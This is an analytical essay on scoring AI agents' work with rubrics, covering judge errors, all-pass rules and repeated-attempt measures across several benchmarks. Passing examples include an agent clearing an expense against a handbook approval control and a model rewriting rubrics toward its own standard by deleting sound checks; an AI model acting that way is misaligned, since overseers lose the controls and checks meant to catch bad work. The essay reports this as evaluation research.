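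Ranking agents correctly is also easier than measuring how often their work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, two to three times the share that human evaluators accepted. A developer could use such a judge to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either one's work would be good enough for a client.

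### What optional criteria are good for

The main advantage of optional criteria is that they show what is missing. If an expert prefers H's memo to D's, D's developer learns only that D lost. The rubric shows that D left out the table, the summary, the questions and the next steps. *JUDGMENTBENCH* similarly argues for keeping rubrics as a tool for analysis, even though they summarized quality poorly.

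A judge can also apply the same optional criteria to every new agent, whereas each new comparison requires an expert to read both outputs. In GDPval, each comparison took more than an hour on average. Automating comparisons saves this time, but the results may differ from experts' judgments. When GPT-5.4 compared the legal documents, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' rankings.

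Optional criteria become more useful as agents improve. Suppose two agents write adequate memos on 97 and 98 out of 100 tasks. A difference of one task is little evidence of which agent is better. But if each task has five optional criteria, and one agent's adequate memos meet 40% of them while the other's meet 70%, the difference is about 150 criteria. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

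An optional criterion can measure excellence only if adequate outputs sometimes miss it. If every agent now puts a summary at the top, a criterion that rewards the summary no longer separates them. Weng and colleagues therefore favor criteria that still distinguish between broadly acceptable responses.

The agents also need to be compared on the same tasks, because an agent that passes only easy tasks may look more polished than one that also passes hard ones. On KWBench, GPT-5.4's quality given adequacy was 3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but on the 26 tasks that both passed, each met between 69% and 70% of the optional criteria.

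With these precautions, an evaluator can use an optional tier to show that one agent's adequate work has more of the listed extras than another's, and to identify which extras are missing. To show that the work is better, the evaluator would need to have experts choose between pairs of adequate outputs of similar length, without seeing the rubric scores, and count how often they prefer the output that meets more optional criteria. If they prefer it only slightly more than half the time, the evaluator should report quality given adequacy as a count of features.

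## When every criterion must pass, and when the judge errs

Some benchmarks pass an output only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, so their designers don't have to decide how much an optional criterion is worth. An agent's all-pass rate is the share of tasks it passes under this rule. On the supplier task, agents G, H and J would pass, but agent A would fail because its adequate memo lacks the five extras.

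An agent's all-pass rate cannot be higher than its mandatory pass rate. The two are equal if every criterion in the rubric is mandatory, and each optional criterion can widen the gap.

### Four criteria or sixty

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The agent gets the files, emails and chats of a simulated project, with 166 files on average. In one task, it has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a financial model and the earnings in a separate set of accounts. Experts wrote criteria only for what each task needs to count as complete, which left 1 to 10 criteria per task, with an average of 4.06. If the experts judged correctly what each task needs, the all-pass rate on APEX-Agents is also a mandatory pass rate.

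In May 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms. The benchmark has 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. In one task, a law firm partner asks for a review of a software company's contracts before its $458 million sale. The agent has to find the clauses that take effect when the company changes owners, such as one that makes an exclusive license non-exclusive. The files contain nine planted legal issues. The rubric has 57 criteria, with four to nine for each issue, covering the issue's facts, its severity, the money at stake and how to respond.

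The benchmark's criteria also cover formatting choices, and an output that fails any criterion fails the task. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report that omits a risk is incomplete. That is a good reason to require the criteria about risks, but not the ones about formatting, since a partner can fix a heading in seconds. The benchmark's all-pass rate is therefore probably lower than the pass rate would be if only the mandatory criteria counted.

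### 96% of the criteria, 27% of the tasks

Harvey keeps a second set of 120 tasks private so that developers can't train on them. The evaluation firm Vals AI ran 44 models on this set. According to the firm's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon led on November 19, 2026. It met 96.30% of the criteria but passed only 27.08% of the tasks.

Most of that gap is arithmetic. If an agent meets each criterion with probability p, and failing one criterion makes it no more likely to fail another, its chance of meeting all n criteria is:

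**P(all met) = pⁿ**

With p = 0.963 and n = 60, this is about 10%. The public tasks average 60 criteria each, and the private ones should average close to that, since *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the private set as having the same mix of tasks. The average has stayed fairly stable as the public set has grown. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* now lists 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria, or at least 57 per task.

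Gemini 4 Argon's failures must cluster, because it passed 27% of the tasks and would have passed only about 10% if its failures were scattered at random. With 60 criteria per task, the private set would have about 7,200 criteria, and the agent would fail about 266 of them. Random scattering would put about two failures in each task on average and leave only 12 or so tasks with none. About 32 tasks had none, so the others averaged three failures each.

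The design of the rubrics makes failures likely to cluster. An agent that overlooks one of the nine issues in the software company's contracts can fail all four to nine criteria about that issue. Some tasks are also harder than others. Part of the difference may come from rubrics of different lengths, because short ones are easier to pass. If half the rubrics had 30 criteria and half had 90, the pass rate would be 18% even if failures were independent.

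Failures cluster much more strongly on APEX-Agents, where agents often got a task entirely right or mostly wrong. The best agent in the original study, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of a task's criteria on average. If its failures were independent, it would pass a task with four criteria about 2% of the time, but its actual pass rate was 24.0%.

The all-pass rate can rank agents differently from the criterion pass rate, because failures cluster more for some agents than for others. In Vals AI's results, Wonder Full met 96.13% of the criteria and Muse Ember met 95.55%, but Muse Ember passed 25.00% of the tasks and Wonder Full passed 23.33%. That difference is two tasks out of 120, so it could easily be luck.

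Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which also uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, adds a check for material hallucinations, meaning invented statements that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. An output with one such statement scores zero, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric.

| | Criteria met | Tasks passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
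| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |

Of the four, Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria but passed the fewest tasks. Wonder Full is seven points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in Vals AI's results and two points behind it here. The two firms use different judges, so the gate may not explain the whole change. But the gate does cover false statements that an all-pass rule would miss, since no list of 60 criteria can anticipate everything an agent might invent.

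### When one criterion decides the result

In the version of the benchmark that Vals AI used, Harvey had removed 17 criteria that no output could meet. Those were about 0.2% of the total, so they would barely have changed an average score. But under an all-pass rule, a single impossible criterion is enough to fail a task. If each of the 17 was in a different task, every agent would have failed 14% of the tasks.

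Harvey also replaced a source document that didn't match its task, and Vals AI fixed a fault that had kept the judges from seeing tracked changes in Word files, even though some criteria were about those changes. The best all-pass rate in Harvey's first results, from May 2026, was 7.1%. Part of the rise to 27.08% may come from repairs to the test rather than from better agents.

Errors like these are common in new benchmarks. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) had people carry out by hand all 175 candidate tasks for *iOSWorld*, a benchmark of phone tasks. They had to correct 44, including some whose criteria described a state the apps could not reach. Experts also did 96 APEX-Agents tasks that they had not written or reviewed, which exposed minor problems in 10% of them.

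Even a criterion that agents can meet can also have too much influence. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at. One bistro is listed as open, but an email shows that it is booked for a private event that evening. The user also asks which files settled the budget and timing questions. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but met all nine criteria in only 220. In another 518, they failed only because they didn't name the right files.

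The all-pass rate on this task was 26%. If naming the files had been optional, the rate would have been at least 87%. The user did ask for the files, so ignoring the omission would be wrong, but most people who only want somewhere to eat dinner would call the other 518 answers adequate. Readers of the 26% figure would probably assume that agents can't choose a restaurant.

APEX-Agents is less exposed to this problem because its rubrics are short and contain only necessary criteria. Even so, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, its main leaderboard now ranks agents by the average share of criteria they meet rather than by the all-pass rate. GPT-6 Astra leads in corporate law with a mean score of 67.9%.

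Vidgen and colleagues originally ranked agents by all-pass rate because "the criteria are all must-haves". They recommended the mean score mainly for training, where credit for partial progress is useful. Under the new ranking by mean score, an agent that met three out of four criteria on every task would score 75% without completing any of them. Epoch AI, an independent research group, still gives the all-pass rate as the headline figure in its description, *APEX-Agents*, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which measure each one uses.

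### How a judge's errors multiply

So far, the calculations have assumed that the judge's verdicts are correct. Suppose instead that an output meets every criterion, but the judge wrongly fails each one with probability f. If the errors are independent, the output's chance of passing is:

**P(good output passes) = (1 − f)ⁿ**

If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good outputs on each of ten mandatory criteria, and its errors are independent, only about 60% of good outputs pass all ten. No single criterion looks unreliable, because the judge gives the right verdict on each one for 95% of good outputs.

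| Share of met criteria that the judge wrongly fails | 4 criteria | 10 criteria | 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 55% |
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 30% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 5% |

This makes scores on long rubrics hard to interpret. A judge that wrongly failed 2.2% of criteria would give a perfect agent an all-pass rate of 27% on rubrics with 60 criteria, the same as Gemini 4 Argon's. Gemini's outputs certainly contain real mistakes, but its all-pass rate can't show how much of the 73% failure rate comes from those mistakes and how much from the judges' errors.

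Error rates above 2% are common. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared models' verdicts on 2,458 criteria with labels from human annotators. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on those it doesn't. The best judge on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%. On coding, where a judge has to read a log averaging 49,000 tokens, the best was GPT-5.4 at 89.4%. Human annotators scored about the same against the final labels, 94.5% and 90.5%, so replacing the model with a person would not have removed the errors.

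On ResearchRubrics, agreement between model judges and people was lower, at 0.72 to 0.76 (1 is perfect) when each criterion was marked as met or not met. It fell further when the judge could also give half marks, which add a boundary for graders to disagree about. Peng and colleagues may have found higher agreement partly because they first removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check.

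The APEX-Agents judge did better still, wrongly failing 4 of the 212 criteria that experts marked as met, or 1.9%. At that rate, about 7% of good outputs would fail a task with four criteria. The true figure may be lower, because the same judge made no errors on 480 reference answers written by the experts, which covered nearly 2,000 criteria. Judges probably make most of their mistakes on borderline work and few on answers that match the rubric closely, so the formula is likely to overstate how often those answers wrongly fail.

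### Strict judges or strict rubrics

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that when good work kept failing, the wording of the rubric mattered far more than the judge. They built 12 simulated cloud-computing systems, each with two security problems for an agent to find. For each system, they prepared two correct reports and four flawed ones. Each flawed report had a single mistake: it missed a problem, invented one, put one in the wrong place or exaggerated its effects. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, they knew which reports should pass.

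They then graded the reports with two rubrics under an all-pass rule. One of the researchers wrote the first by hand, with six checks per system. It passed 95.8% of the correct reports and failed all the flawed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the second, with 12 checks per system. It also failed all the flawed reports, but it passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. Nearly all the checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem.

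Changing the judge made little difference. With three Claude models as judges, the hand-written checks passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports, and the generated checks passed 0% to 4.2%. The study didn't test judges from other developers, which might have given different results.

The effect also appeared in data that other people had labeled. On answers written from a set of source documents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 80.6% of the accurate ones when it gave only an overall verdict, but 41.2% when it used ten general accuracy checks. Many of the failures came from a check against conclusions that go beyond the sources. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

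Evaluators can easily miss this kind of strictness because they often test a rubric on outputs with planted mistakes. A second generated rubric in the study passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its verdicts would be right 89% of the time on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, on a set with equal numbers of correct and flawed reports.

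Asgari and colleagues tried two ways to repair this second rubric. Allowing a report to fail one check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Asking the model to review and reword its own checks for three rounds left the share at 5.6%. They also had the model write test reports, each meant to receive a particular verdict, and compared those verdicts with the judge's. The verdicts matched on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round, yet the rubric still failed almost all correct reports. The model had written its "good" test reports to the same mistaken standard and included advice on repairs.

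### What happens when a model revises a rubric

Reviewing rubrics for gaps and ambiguity damaged ones that had worked well. Over four rounds of review, Opus kept adding requirements to the hand-written rubric, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another.

A different rubric became too lenient. Opus had corrected this generated rubric after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail. It included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system, and this question caught omissions that the rubric's author had not foreseen. During the review, Opus deleted the question for nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague". The share of unforeseen omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another.

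In both cases the model moved the rubric toward its own standard for a good report. When Asgari and colleagues restricted the model to deleting or merging checks, neither rubric got worse on the security reports, although merging made results somewhat worse on a set of conversation summaries.

To find out which checks caused the trouble, they divided responsibility for each failed output equally among the checks that failed it:

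**blame of a check = the sum of 1/k over all correct outputs that it fails**

Here k is the number of checks that fail the output. The same sum over flawed outputs gives the check's credit. This is a case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. If we add the checks to an empty rubric in random order, the output fails as soon as we add the first of the k checks that fail it. Each of the k is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/k.

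Suppose checks A and B both fail a flawed report, and A alone fails another. A gets 1.5 points of credit, half a point for the first report and one for the second, and B gets 0.5. Deleting B doesn't change the verdict on either report, but deleting A lets the second one pass. If check D is the only one to fail a correct report, it gets a full point of blame. Deleting D lets no additional flawed reports pass if other checks also fail every flawed report that D fails.

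By this measure, the model had deleted the wrong checks in its reviews. It and two smaller Claude models removed 186 checks, of which 78 were the only check to catch some flawed report and just 2 had any blame. Asgari and colleagues recommend treating a change to a rubric like a change to software. They say nobody should delete a check that is the only one to catch a known flaw, or add one that fails known good work, and automated reviews should not change or delete any check that came from people or from labeled examples. These rules kept nine out of ten revised rubrics within five points of their starting quality.

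The blame formula needs outputs whose correct verdict is already known, so it can undervalue a check for a rare problem. If none of those outputs has the problem, the check gets no credit, however important it is. This is one reason to protect checks that came from people even if their credit is zero.

### When the judge passes bad work

Judges also mark unmet criteria as met. An all-pass rule protects well against this when an output has several faults, because the output passes only if the judge overlooks all of them. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of unmet criteria and its errors are independent, it would pass at most 5% of outputs with one fault and 0.25% of those with two. The risk of a wrong pass is greatest for work like agent C's memo, which is good in every respect but one.

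An example from Peng and colleagues shows how such an error can happen. A coding assistant has instructions that it must not mention. A user asks it for a password-like key, and it refuses, explaining that it has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is that the assistant doesn't reveal its instructions. The judge marks the criterion as met because the assistant protected the key, even though the assistant revealed one of its instructions when it explained its refusal.

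ShellBench has some evidence on how often each error occurs. People graded 278 criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so about 6% of the passes and 20% of the fails were wrong. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people passed. This second pair of figures is a less reliable guide to everyday error rates, because Koc and colleagues chose the sample partly by the judge's verdict. They did not have people regrade whole outputs. Jang and colleagues had people grade 128 whole attempts at phone tasks, and their judge matched the human verdict on 89%.

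Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that false passes are the more serious error because they put faulty agents into use, while wrongly failing good work only leads to another attempt. They used labeled examples to write a rubric that wrongly passed 11.5% of failed customer-service attempts, compared with 17.3% for a general-purpose rubric. The difference amounts to three attempts, and the judge was a small model, so this is weak evidence for their method.

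Their argument is convincing when a judge checks work before someone uses it. In the supplier example, sending back a good memo takes a few minutes, while accepting C's could mean losing six weeks of production. The argument is less convincing for a benchmark, where a wrongly failed output doesn't get a retry. The failure lowers the agent's published score, and a firm might then reject a suitable agent. An evaluator therefore has to report both error rates, and it helps to report them separately for mandatory criteria, where each error can reverse the verdict on the whole output.

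### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to require fewer criteria. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of met criteria, cutting the required list from 60 to 4 raises the share of good outputs that pass from 30% to 92%. But the list has to keep the criteria that catch real faults. When Asgari and colleagues used only two of their six hand-written checks, they caught 52% of the flawed reports. Four checks caught 74%, and all six caught 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. Whether each criterion is necessary matters more than how many there are, and the harm test described earlier can help to decide which are necessary. Harvey's formatting criteria could stay in the rubric as optional ones.

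Evaluators can also tolerate one failed criterion. With ten criteria and a 5% error rate, this raises the share of good outputs that pass from 60% to 91%. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) reports results with and without this tolerance for 65 office tasks in which an agent must follow a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each task has about 13 criteria.

| | Every criterion met | At most one missed |
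|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 21.9% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default effort | 18.9% | about 41% |

At its default setting, Opus 4.8 is behind GPT-5.5 under the strict rule but well ahead under the lenient one. So when Opus fails the strict rule, it misses by a single criterion more often than GPT-5.5 does.

The lenient figure is not necessarily a better measure of adequate work. Ordinary computer code grades every criterion in HANDBOOK.md, so there are no model judge's errors to correct for, and the extra passes mostly contain real mistakes by the agents. Panavas and colleagues warn that the missed criterion is frequently a control, such as an approval or a limit on what the agent may do. A company that tolerates one miss per task could therefore be accepting failures of these controls. In one task, for example, the handbook requires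 a manager's approval for any unexplained item above $5,000. The approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Opus 4.8 looked up the analyst's account, mistook it for the finance controller's and cleared the item.

Data from Asgari and colleagues show how much harm tolerance can do, even with a model judge. Their label-trained rubric wrongly failed 6 of 36 correct reports, so allowing one failed check could correct at most six errors. But it would also pass the 24 flawed reports, out of 72, that failed only one check. Tolerance helped the badly written rubric because most of its failures were unjustified, but it would make the good one much less accurate. It is safest when it applies only to optional criteria, or when an evaluator publishes the lenient figure next to the strict one, as Artificial Analysis does for outputs that miss one or two criteria.

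A second judge helps only if the evaluator combines the verdicts well. Vals AI has two models grade every output and averages their all-pass rates. This makes the score less dependent on how one model grades, but it doesn't remove false fails. If each judge wrongly fails 40% of good outputs, 40% of them still count as failures in the average.

It works better to combine the judges' verdicts on each criterion before deciding whether the output passes. If a criterion fails only when both judges fail it, a 5% rate of false fails drops to 0.25%, and 98% of good outputs pass a rubric of ten criteria. But either judge can now let a fault through, so a 5% rate of false passes nearly doubles. A majority vote among three judges reduces both rates to about 0.7%.

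These figures assume that judges make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. The three Claude judges in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* gave the same answer on at least 97% of checks, and voting can't correct an error that all the judges share. Judges from different developers, like the three that Artificial Analysis uses, may share fewer errors. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting improves accuracy, but each extra vote adds less.

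The remaining remedy is to have people review the verdicts that decide an outcome. Under an all-pass rule, one failed criterion is enough to fail an output, and in ShellBench a fifth of the fail verdicts were wrong. Good agents also receive few fail verdicts, so for Gemini 4 Argon a lawyer would need to check roughly 270 failed criteria per judge instead of all 7,200, starting with the outputs that failed only one criterion.

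But reviewing only the failures would bias the score upward, because every correction would raise it and every false pass would remain. The reviewer should also check the mandatory criteria in a random sample of the outputs that passed. In the supplier example, that means opening the emails to check for a second delivery date.

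## Three meanings of minimum performance

A mandatory pass rate describes single outputs. But an agent rarely writes the same memo twice, so a manager who runs the supplier task again may get a worse one. A manager at another firm may bring a kind of task that the agent always gets wrong. An agent's "minimum performance" can therefore mean any of three things:

- whether one output meets every mandatory criterion;
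- how bad the worst of several attempts at the same task is;
- how bad the results are on the agent's worst kind of task, or for the users it serves worst.

Suppose an evaluator has two more agents, K and L, attempt each of 100 supplier tasks eight times. Ten of the tasks have quotations in Polish, and the rest have quotations in English. Agent K leaves out something mandatory in one attempt out of ten, at random. Agent L always writes an adequate memo from English quotations and never from Polish ones.

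| | Agent K | Agent L |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate attempts | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks with all eight attempts adequate | 43% | 90% |
| Adequate attempts on the worst kind of task | 90% | 0% |

K's 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. L's attempts at a task either all succeed or all fail, so eight attempts give the same 90% as one.

An agent can also be consistent without ever being adequate. If agent C writes its usual memo on all eight attempts, its worst score is 80%, the same as its average, and every memo still misses the delivery conflict.

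### When trying again helps

K can fail on any task, so someone has to check every memo. A manager who spots a bad one can run the task again, and two attempts in a row fail only 1% of the time. But a firm that uses K for one memo a week has a 57% chance of getting at least one inadequate memo in eight weeks.

Running L again does not help, and comparing its attempts is misleading because eight memos with the same mistake look like confirmation. L is easy to manage once the firm knows that it fails on Polish quotations, because a person can handle those and leave the rest to L. Until then, a firm that buys only from Polish suppliers gets nothing usable from an agent with a 90% pass rate.

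*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, reports results for two agents that differ in this way. Each agent attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. In one setting, a Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks but did not succeed on all eight attempts at any task, while a Claude Opus model succeeded at least once on 17 tasks and on all eight attempts at 6 of them. With so few tasks, the difference between 19 and 17 means little, but the difference between 6 and 0 is harder to attribute to luck. Someone who can't check the work would be better off with Opus.

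### Two ways to score repeated attempts

The share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed usually goes by the name pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the share on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines alongside it. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then:

**pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks**

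Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators have to estimate it. For *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), researchers ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times and put the observed success rates into this formula. The more common method counts groups of attempts. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is:

**(number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n attempts)**

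Both methods need plenty of attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds on 8 of 10 attempts. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts contains no failure, so the counting method gives 2.2%, which the paper presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. The counting method is right on average over many tasks but can be far off on any one of them. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives an estimate that is too high on average, 29% for ten attempts at a true rate of 80%.

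Pass^k needs a verdict of pass or fail. For graded scores, the equivalent is worst-of-k:

**worst-of-k = the expected lowest score among k attempts at a task, averaged over all tasks**

*Claw-Eval* (2026) connects worst-of-k and pass^k by counting a task toward pass^k only if the lowest of its k scores reaches a threshold. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the two measures are equal.

A worst-of-k score can only fall or stay the same as k grows, so a worst-of-16 result isn't comparable with a worst-of-10 result. The score also depends on a single bad attempt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore supplements the worst result with the average of the worst fifth of runs, which is less sensitive to one freak failure.

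### HealthBench's worst of 16

The best-known worst-of-k result comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 with rubrics written by physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI also tested each model's least helpful response because a single wrong answer in healthcare can outweigh dozens of good ones. Scores fell by about a third from the average response to the worst of 16. A drop of that size would take OpenAI's o3 from its average of 0.60 to about 0.40.

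Other medical tests from that year show drops at least as large. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 60 cases. The worst-of-10 score was about a third lower than the ordinary score for MedGPT, a specialized medical model, and two-thirds lower for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

Two papers interpret the fall in HealthBench scores in nearly opposite ways. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, interprets it as evidence that good averages hide dangerous weaknesses in high-stakes situations. Sharma and colleagues claim that agents systematically miss optional criteria and explain the fall that way, which would mean that the worst responses mostly lack polish.

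The fall from the average score to the worst doesn't show whether the weakest work is adequate. Suppose an agent writes the supplier memo 16 times. Twelve memos are perfect and four score 60%, so the average is 90% and the worst is 60%, a fall of one third. If the four weak memos are like agent A's, they lack only the optional extras, and all 16 are adequate. If they are like agent B's, a quarter of the memos miss the delivery conflict and recommend an order the firm can't afford.

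Sharma and colleagues' explanation also has a logical problem. If a model misses a criterion on every attempt, the omission lowers its average and worst scores by the same number of points, so it can't explain the gap between them. The gap could come from optional criteria that the model misses on only some attempts. ResearchRubrics can't be used to check this, because its 303 reports include only one from each agent on each request.

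To find out, OpenAI or anyone else with the 16 responses would need the verdict on every criterion for every attempt, and a label for each criterion as mandatory or optional. The fall for one conversation then splits into parts:

**average score − worst score = the sum of wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) over all criteria, divided by W₊**

Here aᵢ is the share of attempts that meet criterion i, and bᵢ is 1 if the lowest-scoring attempt meets it and 0 if not. As before, wᵢ is the criterion's weight and W₊ is the most points an output can earn. Adding up the mandatory and optional terms separately shows how much of the fall comes from each kind of criterion. In the supplier example, the whole 30-point fall comes from optional criteria if the weak memos are like A's, and from mandatory ones if they are like B's.

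The judge's inconsistency also needs checking, because the lowest of 16 scores tends to belong to a response that the judge happened to grade harshly. Having the judge grade one response 16 times would show how far scores fall when the response stays the same.

### Every attempt, every mandatory criterion

The first two meanings of a minimum combine into one measure:

**the share of tasks on which all k attempts meet every mandatory criterion**

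This is pass^k with success defined as adequacy. Other versions of pass^k could also require every optional criterion, or require only a weighted score above some threshold.

Vidgen and colleagues published it for APEX-Agents, whose rubrics contain only what a task needs to count as complete. Each agent attempted each of the 480 tasks eight times. These are the results for the six agents that run on closed-source models, which outsiders can't download:

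| | Average attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% |

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro perform equally well on an average attempt. Gemini solved more tasks at least once, but Opus solved 42 tasks on every attempt, compared with Gemini's 31. Gemini is slightly better for a user who needs only one good answer from several attempts and can recognize it, while Opus suits a user who will run a task once and trust the result.

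These six agents differ more in consistency than Vidgen and colleagues conclude. They base their conclusion on the similar drop in each agent's success rate, roughly 10 to 12 percentage points between passing an average attempt and passing all eight, and on the ranking staying the same. But Gemini 3 Flash keeps 56% of its single-attempt rate, while Grok 4 keeps 31%. The ranking also changes slightly, with GPT-5 starting just behind Gemini 3 Pro and finishing ahead of it.

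Judges' errors also accumulate over attempts. Eight attempts at a task with four criteria require 32 verdicts. In Vidgen and colleagues' check, the judge wrongly failed 1.9% of met criteria. At that rate, if errors are independent, a perfect agent would pass all eight attempts on only 54% of tasks. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the judge makes fewer errors on clear-cut work, but a low pass rate across all eight attempts still partly reflects the judge's errors.

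Few benchmarks publish the combined measure. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports a similar one, the share of tasks on which an agent's output is fully correct on all eight attempts, but ranks agents by the share of criteria they meet. For APEX-Agents, Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* now specifies three attempts at each of 240 tasks and merges them into a single pass rate. An average over three attempts varies less than the result of one attempt, but it can't distinguish K from L.

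Newer coding agents are inconsistent too. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested each agent three times per task and found that agents solved two to three times as many tasks at least once as they solved all three times.

### Easy questions, asked again

On easier work, the best models are much more consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

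The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 got full credit for only 18.6% of the families.

If Astra's errors were spread at random, it would have answered all 16 correctly in only about 70% of families. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few questions, which makes Astra more like agent L than K. The resemblance is only partial, because the five best models could all solve every family at least once, so trying again might help them, but it never helps L.

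The 86% comes from an exam made up of questions that models tend to get wrong, so it doesn't estimate how often these models handle everyday questions reliably. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, which is lower than the leading models' single-try scores. The results can't show that the models are less reliable than a person, because people's consistency over 16 answers wasn't tested.

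Each question has one right answer, so correctness works like a single mandatory criterion, and the exam comes close to the combined measure. Besides repetition, the exam uses variants to test whether a model can cope with small changes to a question. The single score doesn't show whether a failure came from inconsistency across repeated attempts or from those changes.

### The worst kind of task

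Failures on this exam were more common on questions with images. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, but that share partly reflects how many of the questions have images. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports 316 questions with images and 228 with text alone. Together, these figures imply that an answer to a question with an image was at least 1.9 times as likely to be wrong as an answer to a text-only question.

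GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have nearly the same average on APEX-Agents, but their results differ by profession. GPT-5 passed 27.3% of the investment-banking tasks and 15.3% of the legal ones, while Gemini passed 18.8% and 23.9%. Both did worst on consulting, at about 12%, so comparing only their worst results would show almost no difference between them. A law firm would do better to compare them on legal tasks alone. Performance on the worst kind of task matters most when a deployer can't predict what users will ask for or has a duty to serve all of them acceptably.

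Repeated attempts can show whether a weakness in one kind of task persists. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, sorts its tasks into three tiers labelled go, divert and stop. The best agent solved 11% of the divert tasks on all three attempts, and 11 of the 13 agents solved none of them that consistently. GPT-6 Astra solved the same share of stop tasks on all three attempts as on at least one, so its results on that tier were steady. An average over the tiers would have hidden both patterns.

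A group can have the worst score just by chance. Suppose an agent passes 90% of every kind of task, and an evaluator tests it on ten kinds with 20 tasks each. There is about a three-in-four chance that at least one kind will show a pass rate of 80% or lower. The more finely the evaluator divides tasks or users, the worse the worst group will look. Before acting on a weak group, the evaluator should test it again on new tasks, because a low score caused by chance is unlikely to recur, while a real weakness like L's will persist.

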